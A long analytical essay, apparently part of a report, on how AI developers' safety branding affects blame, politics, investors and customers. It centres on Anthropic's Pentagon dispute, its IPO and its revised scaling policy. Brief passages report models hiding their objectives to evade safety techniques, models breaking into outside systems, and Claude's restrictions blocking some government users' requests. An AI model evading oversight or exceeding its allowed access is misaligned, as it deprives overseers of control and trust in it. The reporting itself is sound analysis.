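Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude without restrictions has hurt the company more than anything else it has done to show its sincerity. In the combined formula, sincerity can only reduce blame, but the Trump administration punished Anthropic for a position it had held openly and wouldn't drop. The response wasn't lenient, and it wasn't a hypocrisy penalty either, because Anthropic had kept its word.

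Godfrey's theory allows for this reaction because, under it, good works earn goodwill only among people who share the value behind them. Someone who thinks only elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools won't admire a supplier for setting limits, even if the supplier is sincere.

### The refusal and the directive

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits didn't seem to worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

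That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

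On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

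Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on March 3.

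Hegseth accused Anthropic of "duplicity" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and said its true objective was a veto over military operations. This sounds like a charge of hypocrisy, but his evidence was that the company wouldn't change its terms. If Anthropic had only pretended to care about those terms, it would probably have given in when keeping them threatened much of its business. It later told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the contract was worth.

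OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that The Information published, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", much the same charge of insincerity that Hegseth was making against Anthropic.

### The government's case

The best argument for the government's position is stronger if Anthropic is sincere, because a supplier with firm moral views about war might act on them during one.

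Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Amodei, made this argument in a four-page memo on March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later told the court that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call in real time if it needed an exception to the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

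According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, Anthropic was asking for power over borderline cases to prevent things the Pentagon had no plans to do. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

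Anthropic replied that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Amodei had also confirmed, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael mentioned. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

That offer matters because few people dispute the government's right to choose what it buys. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic is much harder to justify as an ordinary business decision than refusing to buy Claude would have been.

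### The summer orders

In June, the president issued a memo barring suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's approval. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as Washington going further. The memo also seems to address Michael's worry better than the designation does, because it covers every supplier, whatever the supplier has said about safety.

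The same month, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and developers in India lost access overnight. The order seems connected to the Commerce Department export controls that Anthropic later mentioned to investors. Anthropic described the return of those controls as a risk, which implies they were no longer in force by late October.

The fact that the suspension hit Anthropic doesn't by itself show that it was punishment for the company's safety positions. A government can restrict powerful models for security reasons, and the US government hadn't been consistently hostile to Anthropic. In April, White House officials had held what Anthropic called constructive talks about its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying it.

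### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them in August. The appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation in April and upheld it in September. In the April order, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

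| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, by Judge Lin | September 25, by two votes to one |
| Law the Pentagon had used | Military procurement law, from 2010 | Supply-chain security law, from 2018 |
| Did Anthropic pose a risk? | The government showed no real basis for thinking so | The Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking so |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract term |
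| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |

Lin based her finding of retaliation on the officials' own words as well as on timing. Hegseth had tied the punishment to Anthropic's rhetoric, and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin called the memo's references to Anthropic's public stance direct evidence of the motive. The timing supported her finding because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and no Pentagon record described the company as a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

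The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, but also that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took the second argument as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms wouldn't have saved the company. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left a lack of trust as its only concern specific to Anthropic.

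The appeals court gave more weight to Claude's refusals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation.

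Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

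Both rulings can stand because each concerns a separate designation. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quotes Michael insisting a week after Lin's decision that the label still applied. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Winning may not bring back much of the work, since the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI workload to other suppliers by September, according to its technology chief.

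### What the government punished

Anthropic suffered either for talking about its limits, in Lin's view, or for insisting on them, in Katsas's. The difference matters legally because, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains, punishing a company for refusing to take part in something doesn't automatically punish its speech. The same post treats Trump's and Hegseth's insults as near-admissions that Anthropic's speech was at least part of the reason for punishing it.

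The distinction also matters to developers deciding how much to say about safety. On Lin's account, a company that kept the same limits but stayed quiet might have been left alone, as Anthropic was for two years. On Katsas's account, silence wouldn't have helped, and the company could have avoided trouble only by giving in. On both accounts, the trouble came from a safety position that Anthropic actually held.

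The combined formula can accommodate this if g, the weight on goodwill, can be negative for people who reject the value in question. Suppose an official thinks suppliers should never limit lawful military uses, so his g is −20. Anthropic has broken no promise, so the penalty term is zero. If he rates the company's sincerity at r = 0.5, he adds 10 points of blame, and at r = 0.9 he adds 18. The numbers are invented, but blame rises with perceived sincerity, which fits the Pentagon's argument that a supplier's convictions are the source of the risk.

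The safety brand's own contribution is less clear. In his leaked memo, Amodei attributed the administration's dislike of Anthropic to its failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation, and its holding to its limits. All three were true at once, so their effects are hard to separate. The comparison with OpenAI doesn't help much, because OpenAI reached a deal. A better comparison would be a developer with no safety brand that refused the same terms, but Hegseth's remark about other suppliers suggests there wasn't one.

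In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic listed its safety positions as a risk to its business, warning that they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The possible consequences it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Companies include many unlikely events in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it described something that had already happened. Anthropic still told investors that it expected to keep speaking about AI policy.

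### Whether safety is a left-wing brand

The Axios Harris poll of May 2026, published nearly three months after Trump's order, found a gap of only 1 point between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic's reputation. If the public saw Anthropic's safety brand as appealing to one side of American politics, as Trump's "radical left" label implies, Republicans should have rated the company much lower than Democrats did.

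OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by 2026, Axios reported. The partisan gaps for Meta, Nvidia, X and TikTok also widened. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that large technology companies had leaned left for a decade but that the AI firms had all moved to the right, "with the exception of Anthropic".

This suggests that the AI industry has become a somewhat right-wing brand and that Anthropic has so far avoided the change. Its quarrel with a Republican administration may have protected it among Democrats, who have grown more sceptical of the industry. Just as plausibly, the quarrel may have kept it from gaining Republican admirers. The poll can't show which happened, because earlier rounds didn't include Anthropic. The size of the gap between the parties also doesn't show how popular a company is. The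 Washington Times (2026) wrote that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, which goes well beyond the figures it cites.

A simpler explanation for the 1-point gap is that most people know too little about Anthropic to take sides in its disputes, as Verasight's June survey suggested. The gap might grow as Anthropic becomes better known, although Slingshot Strategies found that people in both parties praised the refusal after interviewers described it.

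Political professionals didn't divide neatly into left and right either. The groups that filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals court included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says it filed the only brief supporting the government. In the conservative magazine National Review, *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* rejected the administration's reading of the April order. Henderson, the dissenting judge, is a Republican appointee, like the two judges in the majority. Many of these people were probably defending free speech or limits on executive power, so their support doesn't show that they find Anthropic's safety claims convincing.

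Changes in who uses Claude are a poor guide to political opinion in this case. The clearest losses came from federal agencies, but the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services were following orders when they moved to drop it within days. Anthropic's net trust among the public barely changed over the year that included the dispute. Any surge in sign-ups that spring could also reflect the attention Anthropic drew with Mythos, which it announced in April.

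### Europe

Constantin points out that this dispute couldn't have taken the same form in the European Union. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would rely on its contract, with no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. A defence ministry could still react angrily and buy from another supplier.

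For civilian AI, the nearest European test of developers' safety claims is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest as bad for innovation.

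These decisions don't follow safety branding closely. Mistral signed the whole code even though its chief executive dismisses warnings about extreme risk. xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, accepted the safety chapter. Developers seem to have chosen based on how they wanted to deal with the law, and xAI's objections included copyright.

The Commission offered every signatory the same benefits, less paperwork and more legal certainty, and told other companies they would have to prove compliance another way. Companies qualified for these benefits by signing, whatever their reputation for safety. This resembles the Italian privacy cases, in which legal duties mattered and reputation apparently didn't. Anthropic's promises are also less distinctive in Europe, because rivals that signed have accepted many of the same obligations.

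Some Europeans, including Mistral's chief executive, treat safety claims as lobbying. He has an interest in saying so because Mistral sells itself as an alternative to American developers. The British columnist who mocked Anthropic's "pious claims" had no such interest, but his complaint was about the company's wealth and would make as much sense in the United States.

The June suspension gave European customers a different reason for caution. Even if they believe Anthropic's safety claims, they can't be sure that Washington will let it keep serving them. A worried buyer might prefer a less careful European supplier. Constantin suggests that European developers have drawn their own conclusions, and notes that Mistral has been building models for defence. The value of a safety brand abroad may therefore depend on how much customers trust the developer's government.

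This evidence consists mostly of legal texts and companies' own decisions, so it shows little about European opinion. Officials can treat every signatory the same and still privately trust some more than others. The evidence on political parties is even weaker, because a company's signature on the code is not evidence of whether a German Green or a French conservative finds Anthropic more believable than Meta, or has any opinion on the question.

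## How investors and business customers react

Investors who think a company has misled them can sell its shares within minutes, so share prices show their reaction sooner than polls or lawsuits show other people's. But prices also reflect the day's other news. Researchers can average out that news by studying many companies, but they can't yet do this for AI developers because few have been publicly traded for long.

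### Virtuous companies caught misbehaving

Zachary, Connelly and colleagues (2023), in *Virtue rhetoric in investor communications*, looked for a hypocrisy penalty in the share prices of large US companies in the S&P 500 over 12 years. They used software to score the companies' letters to shareholders for the language of virtues such as conscientiousness, empathy and integrity. They also searched more than half a million news articles for unethical behaviour, such as sexual misconduct by a chief executive or unfair treatment of employees, and measured how the company's share price moved the day after the first report.

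Share prices fell 1.5 percent at companies that had talked a lot about virtue and 0.4 percent at those that had said little or nothing about it, according to *Hypocrisy penalty*, a summary by Connelly and Trudell of a study they co-wrote. For an average company in the sample, the difference was worth more than half a billion dollars.

Connelly and Trudell write that companies that investors expected to do well faced no hypocrisy penalty, but the abstract of *Virtue Rhetoric in Investor Communications* (2023) describes the effect only as "less strong" for them. The abstract's wording is safer, because a penalty can be too small to detect without being zero.

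The exception also suggests that investors may be reacting because they expect customers, employees or regulators to punish a hypocrite, not because they feel betrayed themselves. They have less reason to worry about that punishment if a company's prospects are good enough.

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen found in 2009 that a record of social responsibility protected share prices after legal trouble. That seems to contradict this result, perhaps because they scored companies on their actions, while Zachary and colleagues looked at what companies said. Good works could protect a company even if talking about its virtue hurts it. Anthropic has done both, so the two studies together don't give a clear prediction for it.

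Investors' reactions also depend on the kind of bad news. *Executive cues of organizational virtue and market performance* (2021) examined earnings surprises, when profits differ from analysts' forecasts. Language suggesting conscientiousness, courage or zeal helped companies regain value afterwards, while empathetic language made the reaction worse. Missing a profit forecast doesn't contradict a claim to be ethical, so this fits the idea that companies are penalized only when the bad news is at least partly related to what they claimed.

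Companies that write about virtue may differ from others in ways that also affect their share prices. The misconduct study also covers general talk about character and ordinary corporate scandals, not promises about a product that later fails. The penalty could well be larger when a developer's model does what the developer promised to prevent, but Zachary and colleagues didn't test that.

### What Anthropic told investors

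Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models might act harmfully at scale without human intervention. The company said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which might make it less able to measure their alignment. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

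Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protections in their contracts. Nolan also counted Dario Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out. When a brand depends on one person's sincerity, an awkward interview can damage it, as can a dangerous model.

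Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Nolan was comparing the prospectus with other companies' filings, whereas Mowshowitz was comparing it with Anthropic's other statements. Both can be right, but Mowshowitz's comparison matters more for a charge of hypocrisy, because critics can point to the inconsistency when a developer warns the public of greater danger than it discloses to shareholders.

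For investors, the prospectus works somewhat like the admissions in the hypocrisy experiments. People who bought shares after reading that Claude might escape its controls can't easily claim that Anthropic hid this possibility. But the warnings also protect the company legally, so they are weak evidence of candour.

### A volatile first fortnight

On November 18, critics published the statement accusing Anthropic of misusing its safety brand. Its shares began trading the next day.

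| Date | Price | Other news at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | Offered at $83 | Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal |
| November 19 | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 | The critics' statement was a day old |
| November 24 | Closed at $81.91 | A wider fall in technology shares |
| November 25 | Fell as low as $73.85 | The same worries about AI spending |
| November 27 | Closed at $91.88 | Share prices rose generally |
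| December 3 | Closed at $121.04, a record | Support for new encryption standards |

Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). This fits the exception in the misconduct study, because investors expected Anthropic to grow very fast. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. *史上最大IPO公司，暴力反弹* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, lists this among the main attractions of the share sale. Three brokers were still positive after the price fell below $83, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026).

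But the first-day rise doesn't rule out that the critics did damage. Zachary and colleagues measured how a share price changed after news broke, whereas this criticism came before the first trade, so there was no earlier price to compare. The size of the rise also partly reflects the offer price, which Anthropic and its banks chose. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about* that the finance scholar Jay Ritter estimated the company gave up about $20 billion by pricing its shares too low.

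The later fall is also weak evidence of a delayed penalty. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) linked it to a broad technology selloff, high valuations and rising interest rates. But Anthropic had also missed a rally in AI shares the day before, so market-wide causes don't fully explain the fall. 财联社 pointed to the large number of shares that insiders were free to sell from the first day. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) called the cause "not immediately clear", which seems accurate.

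On November 30, Amodei proposed federal limits on how fast companies develop the most advanced models, and Anthropic's shares were up 11.4 percent by early afternoon, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). Investors may have been rewarding safety, but index funds also had a reason to buy that day, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close. *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, attributes the stock's large swings partly to the small share of it that was freely tradable.

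Movements of this size would hide any plausible hypocrisy penalty. The gap in the misconduct study was 1.1 percentage points, or about $16 billion for Anthropic at its offer price. If unrelated news typically moves the shares by 10 percent a day, researchers would need about 650 incidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an extra 1.1-point fall. If it typically moves them by 2 percent, 26 incidents would be enough. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, also says that two volatile weeks are the wrong basis for judging the share sale.

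Comparing developers won't solve this soon. Anthropic had no listed shares when it leaked its code or disclosed the test break-ins. Alphabet and Meta had listed shares, but a test accident is tiny relative to either company's value. SpaceX has been listed since June, and on November 23 two states sued it over Grok's images. Nvidia reinstated its chief executive and AI shares rallied the same day, so the lawsuits' effect on SpaceX's share price would be hard to isolate.

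Prediction markets might give an earlier record. Mowshowitz cites a fall of about 4 percent in Anthropic's expected value on these markets when the company reported disappointing revenue. If the same markets were active in the summer, researchers could check whether the break-ins moved them.

### Whether business customers choose safety

Business customers might react more strongly than investors, because a misbehaving model could damage their own systems. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst who regards rogue models as an operational risk that grows as companies give AI agents more access. The analyst lists lawsuits, slower adoption and lost trust among business customers as possible consequences. The analyst also expects Anthropic to have more to say about the problem than almost any rival, because safety is central to its brand.

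Other analysts describe safety as one concern among several. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that costs and trust matter to business buyers, and that many customers were frustrated when Anthropic limited their use of its models. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* mentions reliability and security. These are opinions from firms that advise technology buyers, and they don't show how many customers chose or dropped a supplier for these reasons.

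"Trust" is also vague. A bank may trust Anthropic to keep its data confidential without caring what the company says about human extinction. If a survey asked only whether trust mattered, buyers could have either concern in mind, so a high score would be weak evidence that safety branding matters to them.

Sales figures are more direct evidence of what customers did. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins and Coxon resigned in the third quarter of 2026, yet the company's revenue rose 45 percent over three months, to $16.8 billion. Business customers didn't leave in large numbers, though some may have bought less than they otherwise would have.

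Mowshowitz considered 45 percent poor growth by Anthropic's standards, but blamed the practical quality of its models. He wrote that people had disliked several Claude releases and that a competing OpenAI model was impressive. He also mentioned data retention problems, which do concern customers' trust. Anthropic was struggling relative to OpenAI, whose own break-in that summer was more serious. The incidents therefore probably don't explain the difference, unless customers held Anthropic to a higher standard, which total revenue can't rule out.

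Anthropic's earlier success is just as hard to credit to safety branding. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead in June largely to an early focus on business customers. A company with that focus will probably build the tools businesses need and also promise them reliability, so safety branding may also have contributed.

Research on consumers offers some support for a hypocrisy penalty. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) used two experiments and ten years of data on 3,308 firms, and found that consumers buy less from companies that falsely claim to be responsible. But consumers can switch brands easily, while a business may have to rewrite and retest its software to change models, so it has a reason to stay even if it feels misled. It could instead ask for a discount or stricter terms, as Anthropic anticipates in its prospectus, so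 a count of departed customers would miss part of the reaction. Renewal rates and contract changes at several developers, before and after comparable incidents, would be much better evidence.

### What companies disclose about incidents

If companies regularly lost customers or goodwill after incidents, their filings should show some sign of it, because US law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after. They used Claude models to sort incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk and checked samples against a human coder's labels. They then checked whether the company had warned investors about the type of risk involved in the incident.

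| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk to investors for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, before Google's Gemini told a student to die, Alphabet had warned investors about that type of risk. It had not warned them about the type of risk involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites. Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents whose type of risk companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026.

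Only about 1 percent of incidents led a company to revise the warning in its filings to mention the incident, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent. Self-disclosure like Anthropic's in July is therefore very unusual in filings, though a company may publish a blog post about an incident it considers too small to matter to investors.

The study gives only indirect evidence on reputational risk. For 365 incidents, the relevant warnings named only the company itself as the victim, through liability, fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. This shows that companies expect incidents to hurt them, or at least that their lawyers think they should warn of this. Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures but not costs, so they can't tell whether a company left out an incident because it cost little or because the company wanted to keep a large cost quiet. They also didn't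 compare companies by how strongly they advertise safety. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed, even though OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

Now that Anthropic is listed, investors can base a deception claim on its risk warnings. A company can mislead shareholders by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook agreed to pay $100 million in 2019 over its statements about the misuse of user data. Anthropic's models have already broken into outside systems, so the company will need to be careful about writing that they "could" do so.

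Disclosure may also soften the market's reaction. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and colleagues (2026), who found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for the risk in the price they paid, so the smaller reaction is not necessarily leniency toward candid companies.

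## Whether fear of hypocrisy charges makes developers drop safety language

Securities law requires listed companies to warn investors about risks, but no law requires a developer to advertise that it is careful. If broken promises bring extra blame, a developer could protect itself by promising less. It might keep its good practices but stop mentioning them (strategic silence), or replace a demanding promise with an easier one.

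### When a claim stops paying

Suppose a safety claim brings a developer a benefit b in customers, recruits and goodwill. There is a chance q that an incident will expose the claim as false, in which case the developer loses P on top of the damage it would have suffered without the claim. The claim is worth making only if b is greater than q·P.

As an invented illustration, suppose safety language brings a developer a benefit of 5, and being exposed as hypocritical carries a penalty of 20. The developer then does better by staying silent about safety if the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. If exposure also wipes out the benefit, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

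A developer can also make a weaker claim, which impresses people less but hurts the developer less when it fails. In the table, its benefit is 3 and its loss is 6.

| Chance of exposure | Strong claim | Weaker claim | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 | +2.4 | 0 |
| 30% | −1 | +1.2 | 0 |
| 60% | −7 | −0.6 | 0 |

With these numbers, the strong claim is best up to about 14 percent, the weaker claim is best from there to 50 percent, and making no claim is best above that. Fear of hypocrisy charges could therefore lead developers to weaken many safety promises before they drop any.

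A developer that has already made the strong claim must also consider the penalty for withdrawing it, since critics may call the withdrawal hypocritical too. If that penalty is 4, the developer should prefer silence only when q exceeds 45 percent. The penalty is smaller if the developer withdraws the claim quietly and nobody notices.

### Precedents in other industries

Carlos and Lewis (2018), in *Strategic Silence*, studied companies that earned environmental certifications but did not publicize them. They interpret this as a way to avoid looking hypocritical, and warn campaigners and policymakers that their monitoring of companies may stifle the practices they want to encourage. Researchers could detect this silence because a certification exists whether or not the company advertises it. An AI developer's unadvertised precautions are much harder to find. xAI may have stayed silent for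 the same reason, if Dan Hendrycks was right that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before it published anything, but haste would explain the silence at least as well.

Other companies in legal trouble make more promises, but ones that are easier to keep. *Greening Criminal Records* (Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera, 2024) covers the climate targets of 771 listed American companies from 2010 to 2019. Federal authorities pursued 75 of them for crimes such as bribery and fraud. After such a scandal, a company had about 0.31 more targets than it would otherwise have had, a 24 percent increase over the usual 1.28. Nearly all of the increase was in intensity targets, which limit emissions relative to economic output, so a company can meet one while its total emissions grow.

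Crippa and Kalatzi Pantera's explanation is that a company with a damaged reputation wants credit for a pledge without the risk of missing it. In their survey experiment, 1,752 Americans read about an invented company. News of a corruption scandal worsened opinions of its environmental record by about 27 percent, and a climate pledge partly repaired the damage. The result supports their account of why pledges are useful, but they didn't observe managers deciding which targets to set.

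*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) argues that airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising. Pan Am ran a campaign about its security in the 1980s, during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. A security expert told Gioino that the bombing finally persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word.

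However, Gioino also cites a historian who found that by the 1930s airlines were already avoiding pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work. They didn't want to remind passengers of crashes, a different worry from being called hypocrites. Airlines also lose little by saying little about safety, because passengers know that regulators set minimum standards for all of them. Buyers of AI models have less reason to assume such standards exist, so a developer would lose more by staying silent.

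### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safeguards aren't keeping up with its models, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. It turned its most demanding safeguards for future models into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

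Anthropic (2026) said it changed its safety pledge because its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company couldn't meet the hardest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*).

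The best evidence on motive comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections by then without a pause or something close to it. Anthropic would therefore probably soon have to stop work or break its word, so its risk of being exposed as hypocritical was high. Karnofsky also thought that changing the policy at the last possible moment might send a much worse signal than a principled revision, which is partly a concern about appearances.

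He was frustrated that many people saw any loosening of the policy as "inherently dishonorable". He wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected such rigidity. This is the most direct evidence available that the prospect of blame can make a developer promise less. But it comes from one person defending his own decision, and he also gave other reasons for the decision, including that he didn't think a commitment to pause unilaterally had ever been a good idea.

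Strict promises can also discourage candour. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a damaging pause. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he expected honest risk reports to be easier to write without the threat of a forced pause.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the policy always had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled more than a dozen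 occasions when employees said the policy bound Anthropic. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that such claims were probably partly true, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change, then came to prefer honesty about constraints to a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, similarly thought that openly breaking a commitment showed more integrity than silently breaking it later. Neither response suggests that Anthropic avoided the charge of going back on its word. It probably accepted some blame in February to avoid more later.

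Anthropic still makes promises about pauses. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. These promises resemble the intensity targets in the climate study, because what they require depends on something outside the company's control. Anthropic could keep both promises while the total risk from AI grew.

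### Quiet changes and announced ones

Anthropic explained the February change at length, but it and OpenAI have made other changes with much less publicity.

| Change | How people could learn of it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance (March 2025) | An entry in the policy's change log | Unnecessary complexity |
| Anthropic stops requiring its third security level to withstand sophisticated insiders (May 2025) | An entry in the change log | The threats didn't warrant it |
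| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (February 2026) | A public announcement and Karnofsky's essay | Competition, politics and unclear thresholds |
| OpenAI removes "safely" from the mission in its tax return (released November 2025) | A professor compared the wording | None known |

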